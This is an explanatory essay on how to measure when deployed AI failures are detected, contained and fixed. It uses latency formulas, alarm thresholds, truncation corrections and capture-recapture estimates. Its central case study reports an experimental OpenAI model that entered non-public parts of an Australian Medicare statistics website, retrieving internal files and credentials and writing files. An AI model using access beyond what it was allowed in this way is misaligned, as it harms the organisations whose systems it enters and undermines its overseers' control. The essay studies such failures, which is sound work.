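# Measuring how fast deployed AI failures are found and how fully they are fixed

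## The claim and the four quantities that would test it

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems cannot foresee everything those systems will do in use, so some faults appear only after release. A translation tool might turn a polite sentence into an insult, or a car with driving software might brake hard on an open highway. Many developers therefore release systems gradually. They give a system to a limited group, watch what happens, fix the problems they find and then widen access. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls this iterative deployment. The case for it rests partly on the factual claim that deployed AI failures surface early and get fixed. A deployed AI failure is harmful or unintended behaviour by an AI system that is in real use or acting on real systems.

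Developers who defend gradual release rely on this claim. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that AI improves in steps rather than in one leap, so the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". An earlier OpenAI post, written about two years after the company opened its GPT-3 language model to outside developers in June 2020, said the company had learned far more about safety and misuse from deployment than it could have from research alone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that iterative deployment let the company "find and address gaps before expanding access" after a model in limited internal use behaved in ways its tests had missed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also called AI accidents unavoidable in September 2026 and suggested public reporting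 like aviation's, according to Gizchina's *Sam Altman Says AI Accidents Are Unavoidable* (2026). Weeks later he said the world has to accept some "bad things" done with AI, though not catastrophic risks, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* (2026).

David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for twelve model launches, doubts that this is good enough. He resigned in 2026 and wrote that "the time for trial and error is over." OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, 2026). Robinson argued that the stakes of the inevitable failures grow with the technology's capabilities (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). John Wentworth, who researches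 AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), had earlier raised a more general doubt. He argued in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that trial and error fixes only the problems people can see.

Nobody can check the claim as it stands. "Early" has no unit or starting point. A failure found ten days after release may have begun on the first day or the ninth. "Surface" leaves open to whom, which matters because a user may ignore a failure that an engineer could act on. "Fixed" could mean anything from switching a feature off for a weekend to removing the cause in every version still in use.

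The missing cases are a worse problem than the vague words. A failure nobody found leaves no record, so a researcher who checks the claim against a list of known failures will find it true every time. Wentworth describes an executive who pays software developers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard. The developers can earn the money by letting the program fail silently. The dashboard then improves, but the customers are no better off and in time are probably worse off. Wentworth also discusses leaded petrol, whose harm took decades of large-scale use to show. No laboratory trial would have caught it.

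A commenter objected that Wentworth treats iteration as either working or failing, when a training method can fix part of a problem and hide another part. Wentworth replied that companies will fix whatever their customers easily notice, with or without help from alignment researchers. Neither disputes that visible failures tend to get fixed. Much of their disagreement is about how much stays hidden.

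### Incidents and failure modes

Before anyone can time or count failures, they have to decide what one failure is. An incident is a single event, such as one customer receiving one insulting translation. A failure mode is a kind of failure with one cause or one fix, and incidents are its instances. The distinction matters for AI because the same system serves many people at once. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) points out that a chatbot with millions of monthly users can mislead thousands of them even if it invents facts only rarely. Counting those as thousands of failures, each found within minutes, gives a very different answer from counting them as one failure mode that ran for a year.

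Timing and recurrence are both properties of the failure mode. A single past event cannot happen again, but its cause can produce another one. Paeth and colleagues use a similar idea, the variant, which is an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as a known incident. A failure mode has to be slightly broader than that, because developers replace their models every few months and a test of the claim should detect a fault that comes back in the next version.

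### The timeline

Eight points describe the life of a failure mode.

| Point | What happens |
|---|---|
| Release | The system, or a new version of it, enters real use, by the public or by a limited group |
| Onset | The failure mode occurs for the first time, whether or not anyone notices |
| First harm | A person, an organisation or the environment first suffers from it |
| First outside report | Someone outside the developer puts the failure on record, for example in a complaint or a news story |
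| Developer awareness | Someone at the developer who can act on the failure learns of it |
| Containment | The developer or operator stops or sharply reduces the harm without yet removing the cause, for example by pausing access |
| Fix | The developer changes the system to remove the cause and declares the problem solved |
| Verified fix | Someone tests the changed system and confirms, under stated conditions, that the failure no longer occurs |

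This order is typical but not guaranteed. A developer's own monitoring may catch a failure before any outsider does, and containment sometimes comes in time to prevent all harm. Some failure modes never reach the later points.

Some points are also harder to date than others. Release dates are usually public, but onset is often a guess, and sometimes the end of the harm is too. Paeth and colleagues use the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty components entered the decision process, or when the harm ended, given that many of the children went into foster care. In a case like this, the entry for onset should be a range of dates, and every interval that starts there is uncertain too.

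### The four quantities

Time to detection, also called detection latency, replaces the word "early":

*time to detection = date of the detection event − date of onset (or of release)*

The detection event is the recorded moment that counts as finding the failure, and it means little unless the analyst also states who found it. Several points on the timeline could serve, and the choice can change the result by months. The starting point matters as much. Counting from onset measures how well people watch for failures, while counting from release also includes the time before the failure first occurred, which depends on how often the conditions for it arise. Site reliability engineering (SRE), the practice of keeping large online services running, has a rule worth borrowing. *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale*, published by O'Reilly, starts the clock when customers first feel the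 impact, even if the operator's monitoring missed it. A company with poor monitoring therefore cannot improve its score by noticing a failure late and starting the clock then.

Time to mitigation covers the quick half of "fixed":

*time to mitigation = date on which the harm stopped or fell sharply − date of onset (or of detection)*

On the timeline, this interval normally ends at containment, or at the fix if the developer goes straight to a repair that works. *Incident Metrics*, a guide from the software company GitLab, makes the same distinction between mitigation, when severe impact has ended but the system may still run in a degraded state, and recovery, when the system works normally again. The gap between them can be long for an AI system because a developer can block a topic in an afternoon, while retraining a model takes longer.

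Recurrence covers the slow half, whether the repair holds:

*recurrence rate = failure modes with a new incident after the declared fix ÷ all failure modes declared fixed*

For a single failure mode, the answer is yes or no. For a group, the rate needs a follow-up period, such as a year after each fix, because a fix the developer declared yesterday has had no time to fail.

The last quantity, pre-fix harm, has no counterpart in the wording of the claim, although it is presumably why anyone cares whether failures surface early:

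*pre-fix harm share = harm between onset and mitigation ÷ total harm from the failure mode over a stated period*

Analysts can also report the numerator alone, as an amount such as dollars, injuries, or people wrongly refused a benefit. Despite its name, the count ends at mitigation, when the harm stops or drops, and not at the later repair. Harm from many AI failures is hard to quantify and requires separate methods.

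The four quantities can differ widely, as an invented case shows. A bank releases a customer-service assistant on 1 March. On 10 March the bank changes its fees, but the assistant still uses the old fee list and starts telling customers that a transfer is free when it now costs $20. Customers pay the unexpected fee that day. One of them complains on a public forum on 11 March, bank staff read the complaint on 12 March, and on 13 March they block all questions about fees. They release a corrected version on 20 March and test it on 27 March. In June the bank adds a Spanish version built on the old list, and the error returns.

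Time to detection is one day from onset if the outside report counts as detection, or two if developer awareness does. Measured from release, it is ten or eleven days. Time to mitigation is three days from onset. Harm can be large even when these times are short. Suppose 9,000 customers paid the $20 fee before staff blocked the questions, and another 3,000 paid it in June, when the failure recurred within three months of the fix. The pre-fix harm would be $180,000, or 75 per cent of the $240,000 total. The same error in a product that hardly anyone uses could go undetected for a year and cost forty customers $20 each, a total of $800.

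A single number or success story therefore will not settle the argument over gradual release. The hidden problems Wentworth describes would appear as very long detection times, or as cases with no detection date. Robinson's worry about rising stakes concerns the harm done before a fix. A developer could halve its detection times and still not address that worry if one incident did enough damage before anyone could react.

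Gradual release can also improve one quantity while worsening another. A small trial limits exposure (the amount of use over which failures could occur) and therefore the harm a failure can do, but it also makes rare failures harder to find. A fault that occurs once in a million requests has about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in a trial of 10,000 requests, and will most likely appear only after the developer has widened access. Anyone testing the claim should also decide, before looking at the data, how short a delay or how small a harm would count as success.

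### Where the dates come from

Three kinds of record might supply the dates. An incident database is a public catalogue of AI harms, built mostly from news reports. The best known, the AI Incident Database, held more than 750 incidents drawn from over 3,000 reports when Paeth and colleagues described it. Its staff name aviation and road-crash records as its forerunners. A postmortem is a developer's written account of a failure, its cause and its fix. OpenAI's July 2026 post about its long-running model is an example, though it gives no date for the pause and dates the return to limited use only as "several weeks ago". A mandatory report is one that the law requires a company to file after certain incidents. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires reports of "serious" incidents to national authorities.

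Older fields have measured the same intervals for decades. Drug regulators collect reports of side effects after approving a medicine, and researchers use the records to calculate how many years passed before a warning or a withdrawal. For vehicle recalls, regulators ask when the manufacturer knew of a defect and track the completion rate, the share of recalled vehicles that have been repaired.

Cloud operations are the closest to AI in their technology, and teams there routinely take these measurements. GitLab (2023) advises teams to log five timestamps for every outage, beginning with the first impact on the product. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) uses three months of internal logs and postmortems to study 156 serious incidents in a Microsoft service that runs AI models for customers. It divides incident handling into detection, diagnosis,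 mitigation and postmortem, and reports that automatic monitoring detected about 74 per cent of the incidents.

That figure does not carry over to harmful behaviour. In 115 of the 156 incidents the service returned a standard server error, which monitoring software can detect. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice returns an ordinary successful response, so software that watches only for errors misses it. *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report by Davidovič, used simulation and statistical analysis to show that even for outages, the usual summary figures, mean time to recovery and mean time to mitigation, are poor guides to whether a service is getting better.

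## Deciding when a failure counts as detected

The possible detection dates were only a day apart in the bank example, but in real cases they can be weeks apart, and different people hold the records. An analyst who uses whichever date is easiest to find may measure how soon a company disclosed a failure rather than how soon it noticed it.

### Seven candidate events

| Event | What the time to this event measures | Who can observe it |
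|---|---|---|
| First user complaint | How soon the people affected notice something wrong and say so | The user and whoever receives the complaint, or everyone if it is public |
| Monitor alert | How well automatic checks cover this kind of failure | The developer or operator |
| Outside researcher's or journalist's report | How soon an independent person can find and document the failure | Everyone, from the day of publication |
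| Developer awareness | How soon someone who can act on the failure learns of it | The developer |
| Confirmation | How soon an investigator can rule out a false alarm | Whoever investigates |
| Notice to the injured party | How long the people or organisations harmed go uninformed | The developer and the recipient |
| Public disclosure | How long everyone else goes uninformed | Everyone |

These events can come in a different order, and some never happen. In November 2025 OpenAI split up part of its service for software developers and got a setting wrong, after which some entries went missing from customers' audit logs. The company's alerting missed the loss because an unrelated fault had disrupted the monitoring. OpenAI opened an incident on 19 February 2026, after customers complained. That was 81 to 110 days after the change, which OpenAI dates only to the month. In another case, a network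 outage, OpenAI reports that alerts went off immediately. Both were faults in the service, which monitors catch more easily than harmful answers from a model. Even so, if latency is measured up to the monitor's alert, it is near zero for the outage and undefined for the missing logs.

The date of an outside report can also mislead, because security researchers commonly tell the developer in private and publish only after a repair. The published date may therefore be later than the fix. Using the date the developer became aware avoids this problem but requires deciding whose awareness counts. A support agent who closes a complaint with a standard reply has seen the failure but can't do anything about it. The timeline of a failure mode therefore counts a developer as aware only when someone who can act on the failure knows about it. Laws that start a reporting deadline when a company becomes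 "aware" of an incident have to make the same distinction.

### One failure, several latencies

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model got into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service while researching public spending on medicines. The service is a website of Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI never intended to release the model, but the case is a deployed AI failure because the model acted on a real system.

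According to OpenAI's list of consequences, reproduced in Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics and wrote files to the service, but did not access individual patient records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its own response.

Most of the dates come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the responsible minister tabled in parliament on 23 November, at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranged them into a timeline in Australian Eastern Standard Time. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported the public announcement.

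| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since onset |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. | The model gains access | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 at most |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Agency staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
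| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

A defender of OpenAI could correctly quote 54 days and a critic 97. For 29 of the 43 days between those figures, OpenAI knew about the failure but had not yet told the agency, so the gap has little to do with how well anyone monitored the model. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that it had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). He said the company had since learned that it is better to inform people even with partial information.

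Time zones account for a small disagreement in published counts. The access took place on 18 June in the United States, which is the date Albanese gave. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) counts 84 days from then to the email of 10 September, which pairs an American date with an Australian one. Mixing dates in the same way gives 85 days until the email was read and 98 until the announcement. One day is trivial here, but it would double the detection time in the bank example.

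The detection latency an observer could calculate also depended on when they looked and which source they used. On 24 September, the public knew only that OpenAI had found the access some time in August. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported this from a company spokesperson's remarks to the BBC. The tabled documents gave the exact date, 12 August, two months later. The AI Incident Database lists the case under 18 June 2026, the day of the access, so a reader who took that for the date of discovery would calculate a latency of zero.

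The investigation also changed how extensive people thought the failure was. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the agency to say that a review had found no evidence of access to credentials, but the list of consequences it published on 28 September included credentials. The failure and its extent were therefore detected on different dates, and anyone estimating harm needs the later date.

Timing the failure mode instead of the single incident adds a further complication. OpenAI found the June access because of a review it began after a July incident that affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If both incidents belong to one failure mode, in which OpenAI's internal agents get into other organisations' systems, then OpenAI knew of the mode in July but found the June instance only in August. The latency for the mode would run from its first occurrence anywhere to July, and nothing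 in the Medicare record rules out an occurrence before June.

### Failures without an obvious detection date

A failure should count as detected when a person recognises it, because a log entry that no one reads cannot lead to a fix. OpenAI had recorded enough about the Medicare access from the start for its security team to reconstruct it afterwards, but nobody had looked at the records. OpenAI's eventual search covered "billions" of training and evaluation runs, and by early October the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models go through about 50 petabytes of data, Information Age reported. It had by then informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents.

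Searches like this distort averages. Suppose a developer's monitoring has caught ten failures, each after one day. The developer then searches its old logs and finds five more, each 60 days after onset. Its mean detection latency rises from one day to nearly 21, even though it has become better at finding failures. A competitor with the same monitoring record that never searched its logs would still report one day. Analysts should therefore record how each failure came to light and calculate latency separately for live monitoring and for later searches.

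A complaint that sits in a queue has two possible detection dates, the day it arrived and the day someone read it. OpenAI's email sat for about 35 hours in a public tip-off inbox that agency staff checked once a day. The Prime Minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived, and Bot Mutiny, citing the *Guardian*, reports that the agency first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. A claim that the government knew could therefore refer to any of several dates in that fortnight.

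Time spent waiting in a queue can go uncounted. In the bank example, the harm lasted three days from onset to mitigation. If the bank ends its detection time when the complaint arrives (one day) and starts its mitigation time when staff read the complaint (one day), the total is two days, which omits the day the complaint spent in the queue. The bank can use either date as the point of detection, provided the second interval begins where the first one ends.

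Before some failures, people knew of the risk and did nothing. After the Medicare incident, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) examined the government's preparations and wrote in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* that incidents of this kind "were warnings months ago and are a reality now". Such a warning is not a detection event. It comes before onset, so it would produce a negative latency, and OpenAI could not learn that a model had broken into a website on 19 June just from knowing that models could do so.

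The date of the warning should still be recorded. The AI Incident Database files such warnings under a separate category, the "issue", which Paeth and colleagues define as an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". The time from warning to mitigation measures how long people could have acted but did not. For a failure everyone expects, such as a chatbot inventing facts, this is often more informative than detection latency, because detection is immediate and a short latency is no achievement.

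The detection date is hardest to set for slow statistical harms. Paeth and colleagues describe harms that are spread over thousands of people and may be invisible in any one case. A rejected mortgage applicant, for example, cannot tell from one letter whether the lender's software rejects people like her more often than others. The detection date for such a failure has to come from many complaints taken together.

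### Detection as an alarm threshold

An alarm rule specifies in advance how much evidence will trigger an investigation. Its false-alarm rate is how often it goes off when nothing is wrong, and its expected delay is how long it takes, on average, to go off after something goes wrong. Requiring more evidence lowers the false-alarm rate but lengthens the delay.

Suppose a company receives an average of two complaints a day about wrong answers on medicines, even when its chatbot is working as usual. The complaints arrive independently, so the daily number varies by chance and follows a Poisson distribution. The company sets its threshold for investigating at five complaints in a day. Chance alone triggers an investigation on 5.3 per cent of days, or about once every 19 days. If a faulty update then doubles the average to four complaints a day, each day has a 37 per cent chance of reaching the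 threshold, and it takes 2.7 days on average to trigger an investigation.

| Complaints in one day that trigger the alarm | Average days between false alarms | Average days to the alarm if complaints double | Average days to the alarm if complaints triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 60 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 221 | 9.0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 912 | 19.6 | 3.9 |

Raising the threshold from five to eight reduces false alarms from about 19 a year to one every two and a half years. However, the company then needs almost three weeks to notice a fault that doubles complaints. The added delay is much shorter for a fault that triples them. The same company with the same staff can therefore truthfully report a detection time of three days or twenty, depending on how many false alarms it tolerates. Kwon's remark about partial information concerns the same trade-off, since a company that notifies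 people sooner will sometimes worry them about nothing.

A rule that looks at each day separately wastes evidence. A month of days with four complaints each would never set it off, though four a day is twice the normal level. Better rules keep a running total. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, designed rules of this kind to find groups of people whom a system harms more than others. Reports arrive one at a time, and after each one the rule compares two shares for every group:

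*raise the alarm when the data show that the group's share of reports > β × the group's share of everyone who uses the system*

The analyst picks β (beta). At β = 2, a group that makes up 10 per cent of users triggers the alarm once there is enough evidence that it accounts for more than 20 per cent of reports. The analyst also picks α (alpha), the highest acceptable chance that the rule will ever wrongly flag any group, however long it runs. Dai and colleagues then derive a limit on the delay, which they count in reports. For the simplest of their rules, and leaving out some slowly growing terms, it has this form:

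*reports needed ≤ constant × (ln(number of groups) + ln(1 ÷ α)) ÷ gap²*

The gap is the group's true share of reports minus β times its share of users. If a group with 10 per cent of users files 30 per cent of the reports, the gap is 0.10 at β = 2. Raising β to 2.5 halves the gap to 0.05 and quadruples the limit on the number of reports. Lowering α to guard against false alarms has a smaller effect. With 29 groups, lowering it from 10 per cent to 1 per cent raises the limit by only about 40 per cent. When two groups are overrepresented by the same factor, the rule tends to find the smaller one later because its gap is smaller.

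Dai and colleagues tried three versions of the rule on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. All three first flagged men aged 18 to 29, the group that later research confirmed. At β = 2, the fastest version needed 34 reports and would have raised the alarm on 22 February 2021. The other two needed 61 and 69 reports and would have raised it on 23 and 28 March. All three used the same reports, so the gap of more than a month between the fastest and slowest versions comes only from the choice of statistical test. The fastest version had the weakest protection against false alarms, because its guarantee holds only approximately when there are few reports.

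Dai and colleagues ran this test in hindsight, looking only at myocarditis because they knew it was the side effect that mattered. Someone watching in February 2021 would first have needed a reason to single it out. The researchers suggest that doctors' case studies from early that year could have provided one. For AI systems, too, a person has to decide which kinds of complaint to count before any alarm can work.

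Their second trial used real American mortgage decisions from 2019 and simulated complaints from rejected applicants. It was harder because there were 115 groups, most of them small, and some complaints came from people whose finances gave the lender a reason to refuse. When every rejected applicant complained, one version of the rule needed an average of 519 reports at β = 1.2 and 9,977 at β = 1.8. The higher setting took longer, but the first group it flagged had 1.89 times the average rate of unfavourable decisions for financially healthy applicants, compared with 1.65 times at β = 1.2.

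A group can also be overrepresented in the reports because its members complain more readily, without suffering more harm. Dai and colleagues assume a limit on this difference. If no group reports its harms more than 25 per cent more readily than average, then a group with at least 1.75 times its expected share of reports suffers harm at least 1.4 times as often as average (1.75 ÷ 1.25). The reports cannot confirm the 25 per cent limit, so the alarm's reliability depends on an untested assumption.

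Few organisations that collect complaints about AI work this way. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) observes that many reporting systems do not deliberately combine their reports, and that these systems seem to have had little effect beyond individual cases. Stored complaints are still useful, because an analyst with access to them can run an alarm rule over them to find the date on which the company could have known about the harm. If the company found out soon after that date, the harm was hard to see, but if it took a year, the evidence was available and nobody had combined it.

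### A rule for reporting latency

A published detection latency should specify when the measurement starts, which event ends it and who observed that event. For the Medicare case, one complete statement is that OpenAI's security team recorded the access at most 54 days after onset, through a search of past activity. Another is that Services Australia staff learned of it 84 days after onset, from OpenAI's email. "The breach took 84 days to detect" is incomplete because a reader cannot tell whose performance it describes. If the event is an alarm, the statement should also give the threshold and the false-alarm rate.

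When testing whether failures surface early enough to fix, it is best to count a failure as detected when the developer learns of it, since the developer cannot begin a repair before then. Outsiders often have only the date of public disclosure, which usually gives an upper limit on the time to detection. In the Medicare case, that limit is 43 days too long.

Some observers never find the failure themselves. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the Medicare access "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not written to the agency. The right entry for Services Australia's own monitoring is therefore "not detected by 10 September, when the email arrived". Entering 83 days would wrongly imply that the agency found the failure itself.

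## Estimating latency when the slow and unseen cases are missing

The entry "not detected by 10 September" contains no number of days, so an analyst who averages detection times is likely to leave it out. Many slow failures have no entry at all because nobody has reported them yet. An average of known delays therefore covers only the failures found before the analyst looked, which makes detection seem faster than it is, sometimes several times faster.

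### Why the average of known delays is too short

Suppose new failure modes begin at a steady rate for a year, and the time until someone reports each one follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 365 days. A failure that has gone unreported for months is then as likely to be reported tomorrow as one that began today. At the end of the year, an analyst collects all the reports.

The probability that a failure that began *a* days ago has been found is 1 − e^(−a/365). The average of that probability over the year is 1/e, so the analyst has reports of about 37 per cent of the failures. Their mean delay is (3 − e) × 365, or about 103 days, and the analyst would conclude that failures take about that long to be found, when the true average is a year. The median is also too low, at 85 days instead of 253.

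The reports also make detection appear to get faster over the year, although its speed did not change. The mean delay is 137 days for reported failures that began in the first quarter and 29 days for those that began in the last quarter, because the later failures have had at most about three months to be found. A company could publish these figures as a 79 per cent cut in detection time.

Waiting reduces the bias slowly. If the analyst returns to the same failures a year later, 77 per cent have surfaced, and those have a mean delay of 208 days. The bias is worse when the rate of new failures is rising, because more of the failures are recent. If the rate quadruples over the year, only 30 per cent of the failures have surfaced by the end, and those have a mean delay of 90 days.

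Epidemiologists faced this problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) gives the example of people who fell ill on 31 March 2020, who could appear in a sample of deaths up to 5 April only if they died within five days. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of the incubation period that rose from 3.49 days to 4.69 after correction. The estimated length of quarantine needed to capture 99 per cent of cases rose from 10 days to 14.

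### Truncation, censoring and uncertain onset

Statisticians call this loss of the slowest cases "right truncation." If a chatbot fault began last month and nobody has reported it, it is absent from every incident database, and the analyst does not know that anything is missing.

With right censoring, the analyst knows that the case exists and when the clock started, but not when it stopped. For example, the entry for Services Australia's own monitoring amounts to "more than 83 days". Standard survival analysis methods, such as the Kaplan–Meier estimator, can use an entry like that. Deleting it removes a slow case, and Charniga and colleagues point out that excluding right-censored cases is equivalent to truncating the data.

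Onset is interval-censored when the analyst knows only that it fell between two dates, as with OpenAI's missing audit logs. Charniga and colleagues advise against using the midpoint as the onset date, because that can bias the estimate.

### Correcting for the slow cases

The usual way to fit a delay distribution is to choose the parameter θ (theta), here the mean delay, that makes the observed delays most probable:

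*naive likelihood = product over all reported failures of f(tᵢ; θ)*

Here tᵢ is the delay of failure i, and f is the probability density of that delay. In the exponential example, this method simply returns the raw average of 103 days. The correction divides each term by the chance that the failure would be in the dataset at all:

*truncated likelihood = product over all reported failures of f(tᵢ; θ) ÷ F(τ − xᵢ; θ)*

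Failure i began on day xᵢ, the analyst looks at the data on day τ (tau), and F is the chance that a delay is no longer than τ − xᵢ. If the failure began 40 days before the analyst looks, no delay above 40 days could have appeared, so a 30-day delay is fairly long for that failure, even though it looks short on its own.

*Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases* gives both versions for drug side effects, where the window runs from the start of treatment to the day of analysis. When the onset is known only to fall within a range of dates, the analyst can average the corrected expression over that range. *Estimation of the Actual Incidence of Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19) in Emergent Hotspots* does this for the day a person fell ill.

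The truncated likelihood recovers the true mean of 365 days, but only with many reports. In this example, 1,000 reported failures give a 95 per cent interval of roughly 280 to 540 days. With 100, the interval starts at about 180 days and has no upper limit.

After one year, even unlimited reports would contain no information about how many failures take longer than a year to find, because nobody can have seen a delay that long. The exponential model puts that share at 37 per cent, but only because its formula extends the curve beyond the data. If people instead found every failure within a year, with the same pattern of delays up to that point, the true mean would be 153 days. The pattern of reported delays would be identical in that case, and also if 99.9 per cent of failures took longer than a year or never surfaced. Seaman and colleagues warn against trusting a good fit here, since the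 analyst can check it only over the delays that the data could contain.

### Nowcasting

Nowcasting applies the same correction to counts. It estimates how many failures have already happened by dividing each recent count by the share of the final count that has usually arrived by that age. In this invented example, an analyst reviews the counts at the end of March.

| Month the failure began | Reported in the same month | Reported one month later | Reported two months later | Total so far |
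|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 |
| February | 10 | 6 | not yet known | 16 |
| March | 10 | not yet known | not yet known | 10 |

The nowcast shows no fall in failures since January, although the count so far has halved from 20 to 10. Of the 20 January failures, 16 (80 per cent) were reported within one month. Across January and February, 32 failures were reported within one month, and 20 of those (62.5 per cent) were reported in the month they began. Multiplying the two percentages shows that half of all failures are reported in the month they begin. The nowcast is therefore 16 ÷ 0.8 = 20 for February and 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20 for March.

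This calculation assumes that no report takes longer than two months and that delays stay the same from month to month. *Potential adjustment methodology for missing data and reporting delay*, a paper on HIV surveillance in Europe, explains that no method can let delays change arbitrarily over time, so the analyst has to assume something about the trend. A nowcast that assumes constant delays can't be used to test whether developers are getting faster at finding failures, because that assumption already rules out improvement.

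Researchers who study armed conflict have measured such delays in detail. The Armed Conflict Location & Event Data Project (ACLED) publishes a new version of its event database weekly. For *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data*, Razakason, Racek and colleagues (2026) downloaded it every Sunday from 30 June 2024 to 1 June 2025 and noted when each African event first appeared. They needed the weekly copies because whenever ACLED changes an entry, it overwrites the timestamp that showed when the event was first included.

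For the week of 17 June 2024, the database held 445 events on 30 June and 870 by 24 December. An analyst who had known in June that about half of a week's events arrive that quickly could have doubled the count to 890, close to the later figure.

About 84 per cent of events had appeared after 20 weeks and about 90 per cent after 100. Much of the rest came from bulk uploads of old events, including 3,901 entries for South Sudan from one source on a single day. The researchers removed these before modelling the delays. A developer that searches its old logs for failures would produce a similar batch. An analyst has to decide whether to treat such a batch as part of the normal delay pattern, and the decision changes the tail of the estimated delay distribution.

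Razakason and colleagues also found that events with more deaths and events in democracies appeared sooner, and that Sudan and Cameroon had quite different delay patterns. They did not attempt a nowcast, but concluded that a good one would have to allow for these differences. AI failures probably vary at least as much. A fatal crash is likely to reach the news long before a biased hiring tool does, so a single correction factor would be wrong for both.

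### Heavy tails and the choice of summary

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fitted a delay distribution to 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated between July 2014 and February 2025. Each delay is the time from the incident date to the report date. This measures reporting delay rather than detection latency, since the people in a crash know about it immediately. It also covers only incidents that reached the database, which are far fewer than the crashes in California's official records.

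A log-normal distribution fitted better than an exponential or a Weibull distribution. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve, here with a mean μ (mu) of 2.84 and a standard deviation σ (sigma) of 2.59:

*median = e^μ ≈ 17 days*

*mean = e^(μ + σ²/2) ≈ 490 days*

The fitted curve's mean of 490 days is almost 30 times its median because a few delays are enormous. Abraham and colleagues observed a mean of 170 days, partly because they dropped every delay over five years. Only 3.6 per cent of delays on the curve are longer than that, but they account for 78 per cent of its mean. Without them, the mean would be about 110 days. The curve's 99th percentile is more than 19 years, although the incidents span less than 11, so most of the 490 days is extrapolation.

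Even the less extreme part of the tail is uncertain. Abraham and colleagues used a six-month nowcasting window meant to cover 95 per cent of the observed lags, but their fitted curve puts only 82 per cent of delays within six months. The 75 incidents also had 565 reports in total, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that articles about an incident often come out months or even years after it. If the lags include follow-up articles, they overstate the time to the first report.

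The same study's deepfake incidents show why trends in such data are hard to read. Incidents from before 2019 often had lags of several years, while those after 2021 had a median lag of one day and a mean of 17 days. Some of that change may be real, since a deepfake of a celebrity now attracts attention within hours. But the data end in September 2025, so an incident from 2024 with a lag of three years could not yet appear in them. In the study, 97.7 per cent of incidents after 2021 entered the record within four months, but that figure covers only incidents already in the database.

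The best headline figure is a median with an upper percentile, corrected for truncation and limited to a stated period. For example, an analyst might report that half of the failures that surface within two years of onset surface within 40 days, and 90 per cent within 300. The median is much less sensitive to the tail than the mean is. Increasing σ from 2.59 to 2.8 leaves the median of the vehicle delays at 17 days but raises the mean from 490 to about 860. Charniga and colleagues recommend publishing several percentiles, a measure of spread and the uncertainty of each estimate, and showing the figures before and after correction side by side.

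The median does not show how long the longest delays are. Those delays matter because a failure that does steady damage does more harm the longer it runs. It is reasonable to report a capped mean as well. If every delay over a year counts as 365 days, the fitted curve for vehicles has a mean of 82 days, however far the tail extends beyond a year.

### Failures that nobody has found

A failure that nobody finds has no recorded detection delay, so correcting the recorded delays can't account for it. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and they solve it with capture-recapture. They mark and release the fish from one catch, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second. For AI failures, two separate lists of failures can take the place of the two catches, and the overlap between them can be used to estimate how many failures are on neither list.

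Suppose source A lists 60 failure modes, source B lists 40, and 12 are on both lists. B has found 12 of A's 60, or 20 per cent. If B finds 20 per cent of all failure modes, its 40 are a fifth of the total:

*estimated total = 60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200*

*known = 60 + 40 − 12 = 88, so unseen = 200 − 88 = 112*

The 88 known failure modes might have a median detection time of ten days. But if the estimated total is 200, people have found only 44 per cent of the failure modes, so the median for all 200 is still unknown.

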